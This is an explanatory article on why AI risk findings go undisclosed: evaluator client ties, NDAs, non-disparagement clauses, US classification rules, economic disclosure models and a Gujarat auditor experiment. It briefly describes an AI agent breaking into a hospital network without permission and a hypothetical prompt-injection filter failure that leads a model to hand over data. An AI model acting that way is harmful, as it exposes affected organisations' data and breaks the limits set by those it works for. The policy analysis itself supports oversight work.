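# Withholding of AI risk information under commercial and security restrictions

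## What is withheld, from whom, and by which restrictions

AI risk information is withheld when someone knows that an AI system is dangerous and does not tell the people it threatens, usually because a client relationship, a contract or a government's secrecy rules forbid it. Much of this information starts with developers, the companies that train and release AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the largest). Developers test their own models and also hire evaluators, outside organisations that test a model or review the developer's safety claims, usually under contract. Governments test models too. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026, does this testing. Affected parties, the people and organisations that a danger harms or threatens and that could act on a warning,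 mostly have no part in the testing.

### The information and its first holders

Tests before release can show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's network or helping an amateur make a pathogen. The developer learns this first because it alone holds the model, and an evaluator can learn much less, depending on its access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 while it was part of the Alignment Research Center. It saw several early versions but never the one OpenAI released, and it could not fine-tune them (train them further for a particular purpose). The four evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 get more access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of unfinished models, as each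 evaluation requires.

Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to keep a capable model from doing harm. Once a model is public, anyone with an account can look for gaps in them, and a user or independent researcher may well find one before the developer does. When a developer runs a model only internally, knowledge of gaps in its monitoring stays with the developer and anyone it gives access to.

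An incident, such as an AI agent entering a company's computer system without permission, leaves traces in logs that belong to whoever ran the model. So does a near miss, such as a failed attempt to enter. The targeted company may not have noticed either.

Models also find flaws in other companies' software, such as browsers and operating systems that millions of people use. In these cases the AI system may be working as intended, and the danger lies in the flawed software. Whoever ran the model knows about the flaw before the software's maker does.

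How much detail a warning needs depends on what the recipient can do with it. If an AI agent has entered a hospital's network, the hospital can change passwords and look for stolen data, but only if the warning identifies the systems affected. Another developer whose model has the same fault needs a technical description so that it can repeat the test on its own model and halt a training run. Regulators can compare reports from several companies, which no single company can do, and can order changes where the law lets them. The public needs the least detail, because people can stop using a product or press for a law once they know that a danger exists and roughly how bad it is.

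### The client relationship

An evaluator that works for a developer owes the developer a duty of confidence, roughly as an accountant does to a client. It must not disclose what it learns on the job unless the developer agrees or the law requires it. Common-law courts can enforce this duty even where no written contract mentions it.

Fear of losing the client can lead evaluators to withhold information even when no rule requires it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of developers, points out that formal independence does not remove this fear, since an auditor may still think that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Besides its fee, an AI evaluator can lose access to the developer's unreleased models, which it cannot get elsewhere. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science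 envoy for AI, said that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and the non-profit Redwood Research were unusually frank about a related pressure after they investigated an incident at OpenAI in 2026. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

AEF-1, a set of standards for evaluations of advanced AI, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Disclosure helps readers discount a report, but it does not reduce that dependence.

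The duty of confidence is still useful, because a developer that expected every finding to reach its rivals would show evaluators less, and some dangers would go undetected.

### The contract

Contracts set out the general duty in specific terms. The most common is the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids a party to reveal specified information. METR did its early testing of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude entirely under NDA. It had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and it gave this as one reason not to call the work an audit.

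A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the other party, even true criticism. An NDA has little left to protect once a fact is public, but a person under a non-disparagement clause still may not repeat that fact to discredit the company. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, OpenAI's exit agreements for staff combined both restrictions until May 2024 and forbade signatories to reveal that the agreements existed. Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign one, still had to honour the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

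Publication approval is a developer's contractual right to review, cut or block what an evaluator publishes, and its strength varies. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has previously worked with decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from newer firms.

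Trade secrets are protected by general law as well as by the contract. A trade secret is, roughly, information that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A developer's method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests could qualify, and a reviewer may need to see that method to judge whether the model will keep refusing. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions.

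A court can award damages for a breach of these terms or order the speaker to stop. But the party they protect can waive them at any time. For example, a developer can send its evaluator a single letter permitting it to speak.

### Classification

Governments restrict classified information by law to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. Congress has legislated on parts of the US system, but presidents have more often set the rules by executive order (Congressional Research Service, *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*). Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an authorised official may classify information only if it belongs to the government, is under its control or comes from work by or for it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure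 could do to national security. AI test results could fall under several of these categories, including the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and the development of weapons of mass destruction.

The order has three classification levels. Officials mark information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. To receive classified information, a person must have a security clearance, which is the government's finding that they are eligible for information up to a stated level. They must also sign an NDA with the government and need that particular information. Anyone who passes it on without authority risks criminal, civil and administrative sanctions. Under the Espionage Act, unlawful disclosure of national defence information carries up to ten years in prison.

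An evaluator under government contract must protect any information it produces that it believes needs classification, even before an official has classified it. It must also send the information to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal a connection that meets the standard for classification. The fact that several developers share a fault could therefore be classified even if each developer's own results are not.

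Only the government can lift the restriction. Secrecy lasts ten years by default, but an official can set a shorter period, or one of up to 25 years if they judge the matter sensitive enough. A leak does not automatically end the restriction.

The order bars officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. They also should not classify information when they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. People with authorised access may challenge a classification they think improper, but this is little help to an affected party, which has no such access and may not know that there is anything to challenge. A freedom-of-information request would not help much either, because agencies may withhold properly classified records under the exemption described in FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*.

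### Reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy protects the same people that disclosure is meant to serve. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when that information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard even without data, because a capable group that learns that a nuclear bomb is possible may work out the details. Pointing to material that is already published can create an attention hazard, because a well-aimed warning shortens an attacker's long search among possible methods.

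Bostrom did not try to estimate how common the harms he catalogued are or how they compare with the benefits of information. His catalogue is therefore a reason to weigh harms against benefits in each case, but it does not show which are greater. He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable.

Details of unrepaired software flaws are a common example of withheld information. Criminals can exploit a flaw the day after it is published, while the maker may need weeks to write and distribute a fix. Many security researchers therefore practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the maker first and the public after a fix is released or a deadline passes.

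Trade secrets deserve less public sympathy, because losing them mainly hurts the company. Still, a company that cannot keep them has less reason to invest in research or admit evaluators. Incident logs can also contain personal data, such as users' private conversations or a victim's passwords. An editor can usually remove this data without affecting the finding, so privacy seldom justifies withholding information about the danger itself.

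### The method and the existence of a danger

Most of these reasons apply fully to a method of causing harm but less to the fact that a danger exists. For example, if certain prompts make a model answer questions about nerve agents, the method is the exact wording of those prompts. The danger can be stated in one sentence: an ordinary user can get past this model's safeguards against chemical-weapons questions. A regulator or a business that has built a product on the model can act on that sentence, and only the people who must repair the weakness need the wording of the prompts.

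Withholding the details does not always remove the risk, because the bare fact can itself help an attacker, which makes it an idea hazard. News of a hole in a named product, for example, shows people where to look. How much this helps depends on how much searching remains. If the search is long, the bare fact gives an attacker little, unless people had doubted that such a hole was possible. If the search is short, an announcement may bring an attack within days. But attackers may well find such a hole unaided, so delaying them through silence is only worthwhile if someone uses the time to repair the fault.

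Secrecy rules can protect sensitive details while allowing findings to be disclosed. Under the Obama administration's classification order, officials should, where practicable, put classified material in an addendum if it makes up a small part of an otherwise unclassified document. The evaluator Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. An NDA that covers all findings prohibits disclosing even a one-sentence statement of a finding, as well as the prompts behind it.

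### One fault, two clients

Suppose that an evaluator tests models for two developers, Alder and Birch, and finds the same fault in both. A filter that should stop the model from obeying instructions hidden in documents fails when the text has a certain format, so an outsider could send a document that makes the model hand over whatever data it can reach. Both companies took the filter from the same free software library. A third developer, Cedar, uses the library too but has never hired the evaluator, and a hospital has given Alder's model access to its patient records. (All the names are invented.)

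| Whom the evaluator may tell | Duty of confidence only | NDA that covers all findings | Classified work for a government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, about its own model | Yes | Yes | Only staff with clearance, a signed NDA and a need to know |
| Birch, about Alder's model | With Alder's consent | With Alder's consent | Only staff who meet the same conditions |
| Cedar | A general warning that identifies no client | With the consent of the client whose results it uses | Only staff who meet the same conditions |
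| The hospital | About Alder's model, with Alder's consent | With Alder's consent | No, unless the agency authorises an emergency disclosure |
| A regulator | With consent, or where a law requires or protects the report | With consent, or where a law requires or protects the report | Only officials who meet the access conditions |
| The public | A general warning that identifies no client | With the consent of each client whose results it uses | Not until the government declassifies the finding |

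In the private engagements, Alder and Birch each learn that they have the fault and can repair it. Neither learns that the other has it too, which would suggest that the fault is in the shared library and not in their own code. Under a bare duty of confidence, the evaluator can still issue a general warning about the library. Whether it does depends on how it expects its clients to react, because the market is so small that readers may guess whom it has tested. The NDA prohibits even a general warning, and Alder's consent releases only Alder's results. If the contract also has a non-disparagement clause, the evaluator may have to avoid criticising Alder even after Cedar has found and published the fault.

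If the evaluator did the work for an agency that classified the results, Alder and Birch cannot authorise their disclosure, and their engineers may not be told of a fault in their own products. In an emergency, the agency's head or a designee can authorise disclosure to people without clearance when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, but the evaluator cannot. Results from the evaluator's private engagements stay outside the classification order as long as the government did not commission them and neither owns nor controls them.

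Something similar happened in 2026, though the fault there was in the tests themselves. In late July, the evaluator Irregular told four developers about break-ins that came from one issue, and the companies disclosed them separately over seven weeks (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026). In October, a person familiar with talks between developers and evaluators told Reuters about a proposal to prevent leaks by barring evaluators who work inside one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also make it less likely that anyone outside Alder and Birch saw both results.

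## Economic theory: when holders of bad news disclose it, hide it or avoid learning it

An NDA keeps a finding from affected parties only if someone would otherwise have told them. Economists showed formally in 1980 and 1981 that, under certain conditions, a firm gains nothing by withholding bad news, because customers assume the worst when it stays silent. Most of those conditions fail for AI risk information, some of them because of secrecy agreements. A duty to disclose can also backfire by discouraging firms from looking for dangers.

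### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and cannot lie about the number, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards, but he can say nothing or give a vague answer such as "at least six". A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. The seller can anticipate this reasoning, so he states the true number.

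The same reasoning applies to any quality that varies. Suppose that products range evenly in quality from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller kept silent, buyers would pay the average, 1/2, so sellers with quality above 1/2 would do better by proving it. Once they have, the remaining products average 1/4, buyers pay 1/4 for them, and sellers with quality between 1/4 and 1/2 have a reason to disclose. The price of undisclosed products keeps halving, until every seller with quality above 0 has a reason to disclose. Economists call this unravelling. A quicker proof is that buyers pay the average quality for any group of silent sellers, so unless all the sellers in the group have the same quality, the best of them would gain by disclosing.

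Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman conceals is unfavourable, so the salesman might as well reveal everything. Neither argument relies on competition or repeat business. Grossman chose a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again because that seller has the strongest motive to mislead.

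The arguments do rely on several other assumptions:

- The seller knows the quality, and buyers know that he knows it.
- He can prove a true claim and cannot get away with a false one.
- Proof costs him nothing, in money or in secrets.
- He is free to speak.
- Buyers know what could be wrong with the product and draw the right conclusion from silence.
- What he earns depends on what his audience believes.

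Grossman said that the result fails when disclosure is costly, and he asked for "extreme caution" in treating his policy conclusion that costless disclosure needs no law. If quality is spread evenly from zero and disclosure costs c, a seller of quality t is indifferent when his return from disclosing, t − c, equals the average quality of the silent sellers below him, t/2. This gives t = 2c, so a cost of one tenth of the best product's value keeps the worst fifth of sellers silent. For a developer, the cost could be the loss of a trade secret that it cannot separate from the proof. The models also leave out information hazards, because in them true information never helps an attacker.

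Buyers may not know what to be suspicious of. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a market in which some consumers are unaware that a product could have a particular adverse effect. In this model, the larger the share of unaware consumers, the less likely the firm is to disclose. Similarly, a company that does not know documents can contain hidden instructions will not wonder why a developer's safety report omits them. Grossman thought that disclosure laws seemed most useful when a buyer does not know what to ask.

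Milgrom worked out a version in which the salesman has many test results but even an alert buyer can take in only a few. The salesman reports his best ones, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. This inference is sound but imprecise, because an unreported result could be anything from slightly worse to disastrous. A developer choosing which benchmark scores to put in an announcement is in a similar position to the salesman.

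The last assumption is probably the weakest for AI. Unravelling works because buyers pay less when a seller stays silent, so it protects people who are deciding whether to buy. A hospital that someone else's AI agent might break into buys nothing from the agent's developer, so the hospital's suspicion of the developer's silence doesn't reduce the developer's sales.

### When the audience cannot tell who knows

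Milgrom admitted that the buyer in his model has an unusual power to check whether the salesman has reported everything he knows. He suggested a model in which the buyer cannot tell how much data the salesman has, but did not pursue it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts when releasing it would move the share price without changing future earnings. In his model, the audience does not know whether a silent manager has any information, so managers with bad news can hide among those with no news.

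The earlier example shows how many can hide. Quality again runs evenly from 0 to 1, but only a share q of parties know their own quality. The remaining 1 − q do not know it and cannot prove that they do not. Let t be the quality below which informed parties stay silent. The silent group then has two parts:

- uninformed parties, who make up 1 − q of the total and have average quality 1/2;
- informed parties below t, who make up qt of the total and have average quality t/2.

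The audience values a silent party at the average of the whole group. An informed party of quality exactly t must be indifferent between speaking, which earns t, and silence, so that average must itself equal t:

[(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt] = t

Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

At q = 3/4 the square root is 1/2, so t = (1/2 − 1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. Informed parties whose news is in the worst third stay silent. These parties and the uninformed each make up a quarter of all parties, so half of the silent parties are hiding bad news.

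| Share of parties who know (q) | Informed parties stay silent below | Share of all parties who are silent | Share of silent parties who know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even when 99% of parties know their quality, those in the worst eleventh gain by staying silent, so their bad news stays hidden. Such silence lowers the audience's valuation of parties that don't know their quality. When three-quarters of parties are informed (q = 3/4), the audience values all silent parties at 1/3, although the uninformed ones have an average quality of 1/2. A party that knows its quality is 0 also gets 1/3 by staying silent.

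An ignorant firm would like to prove its ignorance and could, in principle, hire an auditor to certify it. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that this fails because a private auditor cannot find out whether a firm is hiding information. A government has a better chance because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

Inconclusive tests have a similar effect. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test occasionally fails to give a clear answer. He announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. AI evaluations offer many opportunities to hide bad results this way, because it is often unclear what a result shows. A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the ability, or may just have had poor tools and too little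 time.

If outsiders learn that an evaluator tested a particular model for cyberattack capability and got a clear result, q becomes 1 for that developer, and they can no longer attribute its silence to ignorance. A public register listing only the date and subject of each evaluation would therefore put pressure on developers to publish their results, without revealing any method of attack.

### Agreements that hide their own existence

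An NDA that conceals the fact of an evaluation removes that pressure. Suppose outsiders think 3/4 of developers have tested for some fault, and one developer has received the worst possible result. Customers who hear nothing will value its product at 0 if the evaluation is public knowledge, and at 1/3 if it is secret. A visible NDA does not help the developer much, because the developer can waive it at any time and customers will ask why it has not. When an agency classifies good and bad results alike, however, the developer cannot waive the restriction, so outsiders learn nothing from its silence.

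Contracts of this kind exist in other industries. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, cite earlier work on credit-rating agencies whose contracts let a firm keep secret both its rating and the fact that it was rated. They also point out that a right to stay silent is worthless if a buyer can ask, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the law requires a truthful answer. A legal system that wants to preserve the right must therefore let the seller lie in reply. An NDA that forbids signatories from revealing its existence creates the same difficulty, because they cannot truthfully answer yes without breaching it when someone asks whether a contract prevents them from talking.

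The audience in Dye's model knows what share of parties is informed, but a hidden agreement can leave an audience wrong about who is free to speak, which is worse than leaving it uncertain. OpenAI's former exit agreements, which required departing staff to keep the agreements themselves secret, could have had this effect.

As an invented example, suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding a serious hazard, and that a former employee who was free to speak would reveal such a hazard 80% of the time. If she says nothing, their estimate falls to about 5% (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, divided by 0.04 + 0.8). If everyone knows that she signed a binding agreement not to speak, her silence is not evidence either way and the estimate stays at 20%. If the agreement is secret, outsiders lower their estimate to 5% when it should stay at 20%. A second silent signatory lowers it to about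 1% if they treat the two as independent witnesses, so the company looks safer as more people sign. When such agreements become public, outsiders have reason to discount the silence of former staff at other companies too, including companies that never used them.

### The incentive not to test

Firms choose whether to test, and what they must do with the results affects that choice. The discussion so far has left this out by treating whether a party knows its quality as a matter of chance.

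Take a product that sells for 100 if buyers think it safe and 40 if they know it has a certain hazard. The probability of the hazard is 0.2, and a test costing 2 would reveal it. Suppose first that buyers are unsuspecting and pay 100 unless told of the hazard. A firm that does not test earns 100. A firm that tests and must disclose the result can expect to earn 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 86. The duty to disclose therefore raises the effective cost of the test from 2 to 14. Testing may have other benefits, such as allowing the firm to repair the hazard before it causes an expensive accident. If those benefits are worth more than 2 but less than 14, the firm will test only if it may keep the result to itself.

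More suspicious buyers would pay 88 for an untested product, the average of 100 and 40 weighted by their probabilities. If firms have a duty to disclose and obey it, buyers take silence to mean that the firm has not tested, so an untested product sells for 88. A firm that tests would also sell for 88 on average, but would have spent 2 on the test, so again nobody tests. Without the duty, firms have a reason to test, because they can announce a good result and hide a bad one. If half of all firms can test for 2 and the other half cannot test at any reasonable price, then of every 100 firms, 40 announce that their product is safe and sell at 100. The silent 60 consist of 50 that never tested and 10 that found the hazard, and buyers pay (50 × 88 + 10 × 40) / 60 = 80 for their products. The 10 sell at 80 instead of 40 because buyers cannot tell them from the 50, so they "ride on the coattails"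 of the untested firms, as Polinsky and Shavell put it.

| Rule | Tests per 100 firms | Hazards disclosed | Hazards known to the firm and hidden | Hazards nobody knows about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| No duty | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Duty to disclose, and to test where a test costs 2 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The duty to disclose on its own therefore produces no disclosures in this example. Whether that makes it a bad rule depends on what value the tests create. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers who have a right to silence investigate too much, because part of their gain comes at the expense of others and creates no value. On this view, a duty to disclose is useful because it discourages wasteful tests.

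Polinsky and Shavell found that either a duty to disclose product risks or a right to withhold them can be the better rule. A firm gets only part of the benefit of better-informed purchases, because the rest goes to customers. With a straight-line demand curve and a duty to disclose, the firm gets exactly half of a test's social value. If a test costs 2 and is worth 3 to society, the firm gains only 1.5 and does not run it. The right to withhold bad results can make up for this shortfall, but it leaves some customers uninformed. They could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger. For AI, a firm's share of the benefit is probably well below half when most of the potential victims are not its customers, which makes too little testing the more likely problem.

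Firms that already suspect a problem have a further reason not to investigate. Bar-Gill and Porat give the example of a homeowner who, after ten years in her house, thinks there may be water under the foundations. If she hires a surveyor and must disclose the report, bad news lowers the price. Otherwise, buyers treat her house like any other whose owner has not checked. So where a finding would lead to repairs, a duty to disclose can discourage the owners who most need to investigate from doing so. A developer whose engineers have seen a model behave oddly is in much the same position.

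One remedy is to require tests as well. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would be desirable if a government could regulate testing perfectly, but their examples show that real testing rules fall far short of that. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke. A list of mandatory AI tests would presumably have similar gaps, and a developer could avoid learning awkward facts by testing only what the list names. Reporting laws have this problem whenever they apply only to what a developer already knows.

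Liability can supply some of the missing incentive. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care in making its product pays nothing, so its incentives to test and disclose don't change. Under strict liability, the firm pays for harm however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation no longer care about the risk, so bad news does not reduce sales, and the firm wants to know the risk in order to set its price. If customers can take precautions, the firm also has a reason to publish bad news so that they will. Grossman made a similar argument about warranties. A seller who cannot prove quality can promise to pay if the product fails, and buyers will suspect a seller who refuses. Both mechanisms require that victims can trace the harm to the firm and that the firm can afford to pay, which is doubtful for the largest harms feared from AI.

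### An evaluator paid by the firm it tests

An evaluator has no product whose price would fall, so one might expect it to be more forthcoming. Its difficulty is that the benefit of a warning goes to other people while the evaluator bears the cost. Recall the invented evaluator that found a faulty filter in Alder's model and knew that Cedar used the same one. Let B be the harm that Cedar and its customers would avoid if warned, and a the share of B that the evaluator receives in fees or thanks. Let V be the future profit it expects from Alder, and p the probability that a warning ends the relationship. Considering only money, it warns Cedar if

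aB > pV

If B is 200, V is 10 and p is 0.6, the warning would save other people 200 and cost the evaluator 6. But a is close to zero, because Cedar never hired the evaluator and has no obligation to pay for advice it did not request, so the evaluator says nothing. An NDA adds damages to the right-hand side, but in this example the evaluator would keep quiet even without one.

The 6 is hardly a loss to society, because another firm gains it if Alder moves its business to an equally good evaluator. Society loses only if Alder responds by admitting no evaluators at all.

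Evaluators' integrity gives Cedar only limited protection, because the client, Alder, chooses the evaluator. Even if nine evaluators out of ten would warn Cedar whatever the consequences for themselves, Alder can hire the tenth. Changing this result requires making evaluators' income independent of the client's wishes, for example by assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund. Researchers tried a similar approach with auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

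Reputation, the usual answer to this problem, deters an evaluator from hiding a fault only if outsiders are likely enough to discover it. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) provides the standard model. As *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises it, sellers expect future prices above their costs and keep quality high so as not to lose those profits. If a name for candour earns an evaluator an extra 1 a year, that income is worth 10 today at an interest rate of 10%. Hiding the fault saves it 6. If outsiders would later find out with probability d, its expected loss from hiding is 10d, so candour is worthwhile only if d is at least 0.6. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected loss is only 1, and reputation gives the evaluator little reason to disclose.

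Reputation can therefore keep an evaluator honest when outsiders regularly learn what it knew and when, and can affect its income. Financial auditors sometimes face this pressure after a bankruptcy, when investigators go through their files. AI evaluators could face it if regulators or insurers insisted on evaluators with a good record. A developer that expected good results would then pay extra for a strict evaluator, because that evaluator's approval would convince people.

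NDAs have the opposite effect because they keep d low. An evaluator can also be accurate in every report it publishes without ever mentioning the findings it withholds. Outsiders will not think less of it, and developers may well prefer it for its discretion. Reputation should therefore do more to keep published findings accurate than to get unpublished ones disclosed.

### Confidentiality as a condition of sharing

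Secrecy can also lead organisations to share more information with each other. Suppose several developers consider exchanging reports of faults and incidents. Each expects to learn things worth 5 from the others, but has a 0.2 chance of having to report a hazard of its own. If customers see that report, the developer earns 40 from its sale instead of 100. If the group publishes every report, membership therefore costs a developer 0.2 × 60 = 12 on average, which is more than the 5 it gains, so no developer joins. If the group promises confidentiality but leaks a fraction λ of its reports, the expected cost is 12λ, and developers join as long as λ is below 5/12, or about 42%.

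The same applies to giving evaluators access. The closest formal support is Polinsky and Shavell's finding that firms learn more about their products when they are allowed to withhold bad results. Their model covers only firms and customers, so extending the finding to evaluators and to exchanges between rivals is an inference, though a reasonable one.

Confidentiality can increase the number of faults found while reducing the number that affected parties hear about. In a hypothetical case, ten developers each have a model with a serious fault that only an outside evaluator would discover. Eight would admit an evaluator under full confidentiality, but only three would if the evaluator could publish. Affected parties would hear about three faults with publication and none with confidentiality. Confidentiality may still protect more people, but only if the eight developers repair more than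 three of the faults. These numbers are invented, and the real ones cannot be derived from theory. The comparison also assumes that a repair is enough. If an AI agent has already copied a hospital's patient records, repairing the model does not help the hospital, which needs to be told.

Bar-Gill and Porat analyse a compromise for ordinary sales, in which the seller must disclose material information, but only after the parties conclude the contract. The seller has more reason to investigate than under immediate disclosure, because bad news no longer affects the price, and the buyer still learns about the water in time to protect the foundations. For this to work, courts must refuse to enforce clauses that cancel the sale when bad news arrives. A time limit on an evaluator's NDA would similarly delay disclosure, as coordinated vulnerability disclosure does for software flaws. The developer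 would get a fixed period to repair the fault in private, after which the evaluator could warn others. A longer period makes developers more willing to give evaluators access, but leaves Cedar and its customers exposed for longer.

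## Experiments and field studies from other industries

The model of the client-paid evaluator predicts that evaluators will hide bad news if their clients can replace them. Economists tested a close version of this in Gujarat, India, where factories hire the auditors who measure their pollution. The auditors behaved about as badly as the model predicts, but became much more truthful when the factories could no longer choose and pay them.

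### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory picks and pays the auditor. The scheme's safeguards include the regulator's power to strike off an auditor who files false reports and a ban on any firm auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

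Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these incentives in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
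- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

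The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end, the researchers ran repeat checks at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors that this could happen.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) in boiler smoke. For 73% of plants, they reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, which look compliant without looking suspiciously good. In the repeat checks, 59% of plants were above the limit. The table shows results for all pollutants in the last audit season, calculated from the researchers' regression estimates.

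| Readings within the legal limit | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. But 39% of auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of readings in the repeat checks.

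Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was less likely to report a reading as compliant when paid by the central fund than when paid by the plant. The improvement therefore did not come from choosing more honest auditors, which suggests that an evaluator's candour depends heavily on who pays it and who checks its work.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. This result is less solid than the one about false readings, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of it. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within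 the legal limit hardly changed.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator was much more likely to punish them severely. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure notice or ordered utilities cut off over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Truthful audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the plant had reason to fear the regulator's response. An honest AI evaluation sent to an agency that never acts on such reports would probably change very little.

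The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They doubt that the parts would work well alone. An auditor could take higher pay and still falsify readings, and checks do little good if plants can keep rehiring the most lenient auditor. The experiment therefore gives little support to an AI scheme that copies only the central fund.

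Copying Gujarat's checks for AI would be hard. In Gujarat, a second team could test the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with the legal limit. AI has no agreed measure of risks such as how much a model helps a novice break into a network, so two competent teams can honestly get different answers.

The small number of evaluations also weakens random checking. If each result has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of facing at least one check (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while an evaluator that slants the results of three AI evaluations has only a 49% chance. Regulators would have to repeat a larger share of AI evaluations for the same deterrence, and each repeat means giving a second team access to an unreleased model. Random assignment also needs a pool of evaluators that can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the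 first year of the experiment, many more than the number of evaluators that could currently test a frontier model to a similar standard.

A more basic difference is that Gujarat's auditors lied in reports that the regulator was entitled to see, whereas an AI evaluator under an NDA may say nothing. The experiment is good evidence that independent pay and checks make reports more truthful, but it did not test whether they lead an auditor to warn people who never receive the report.

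### Near misses in aviation

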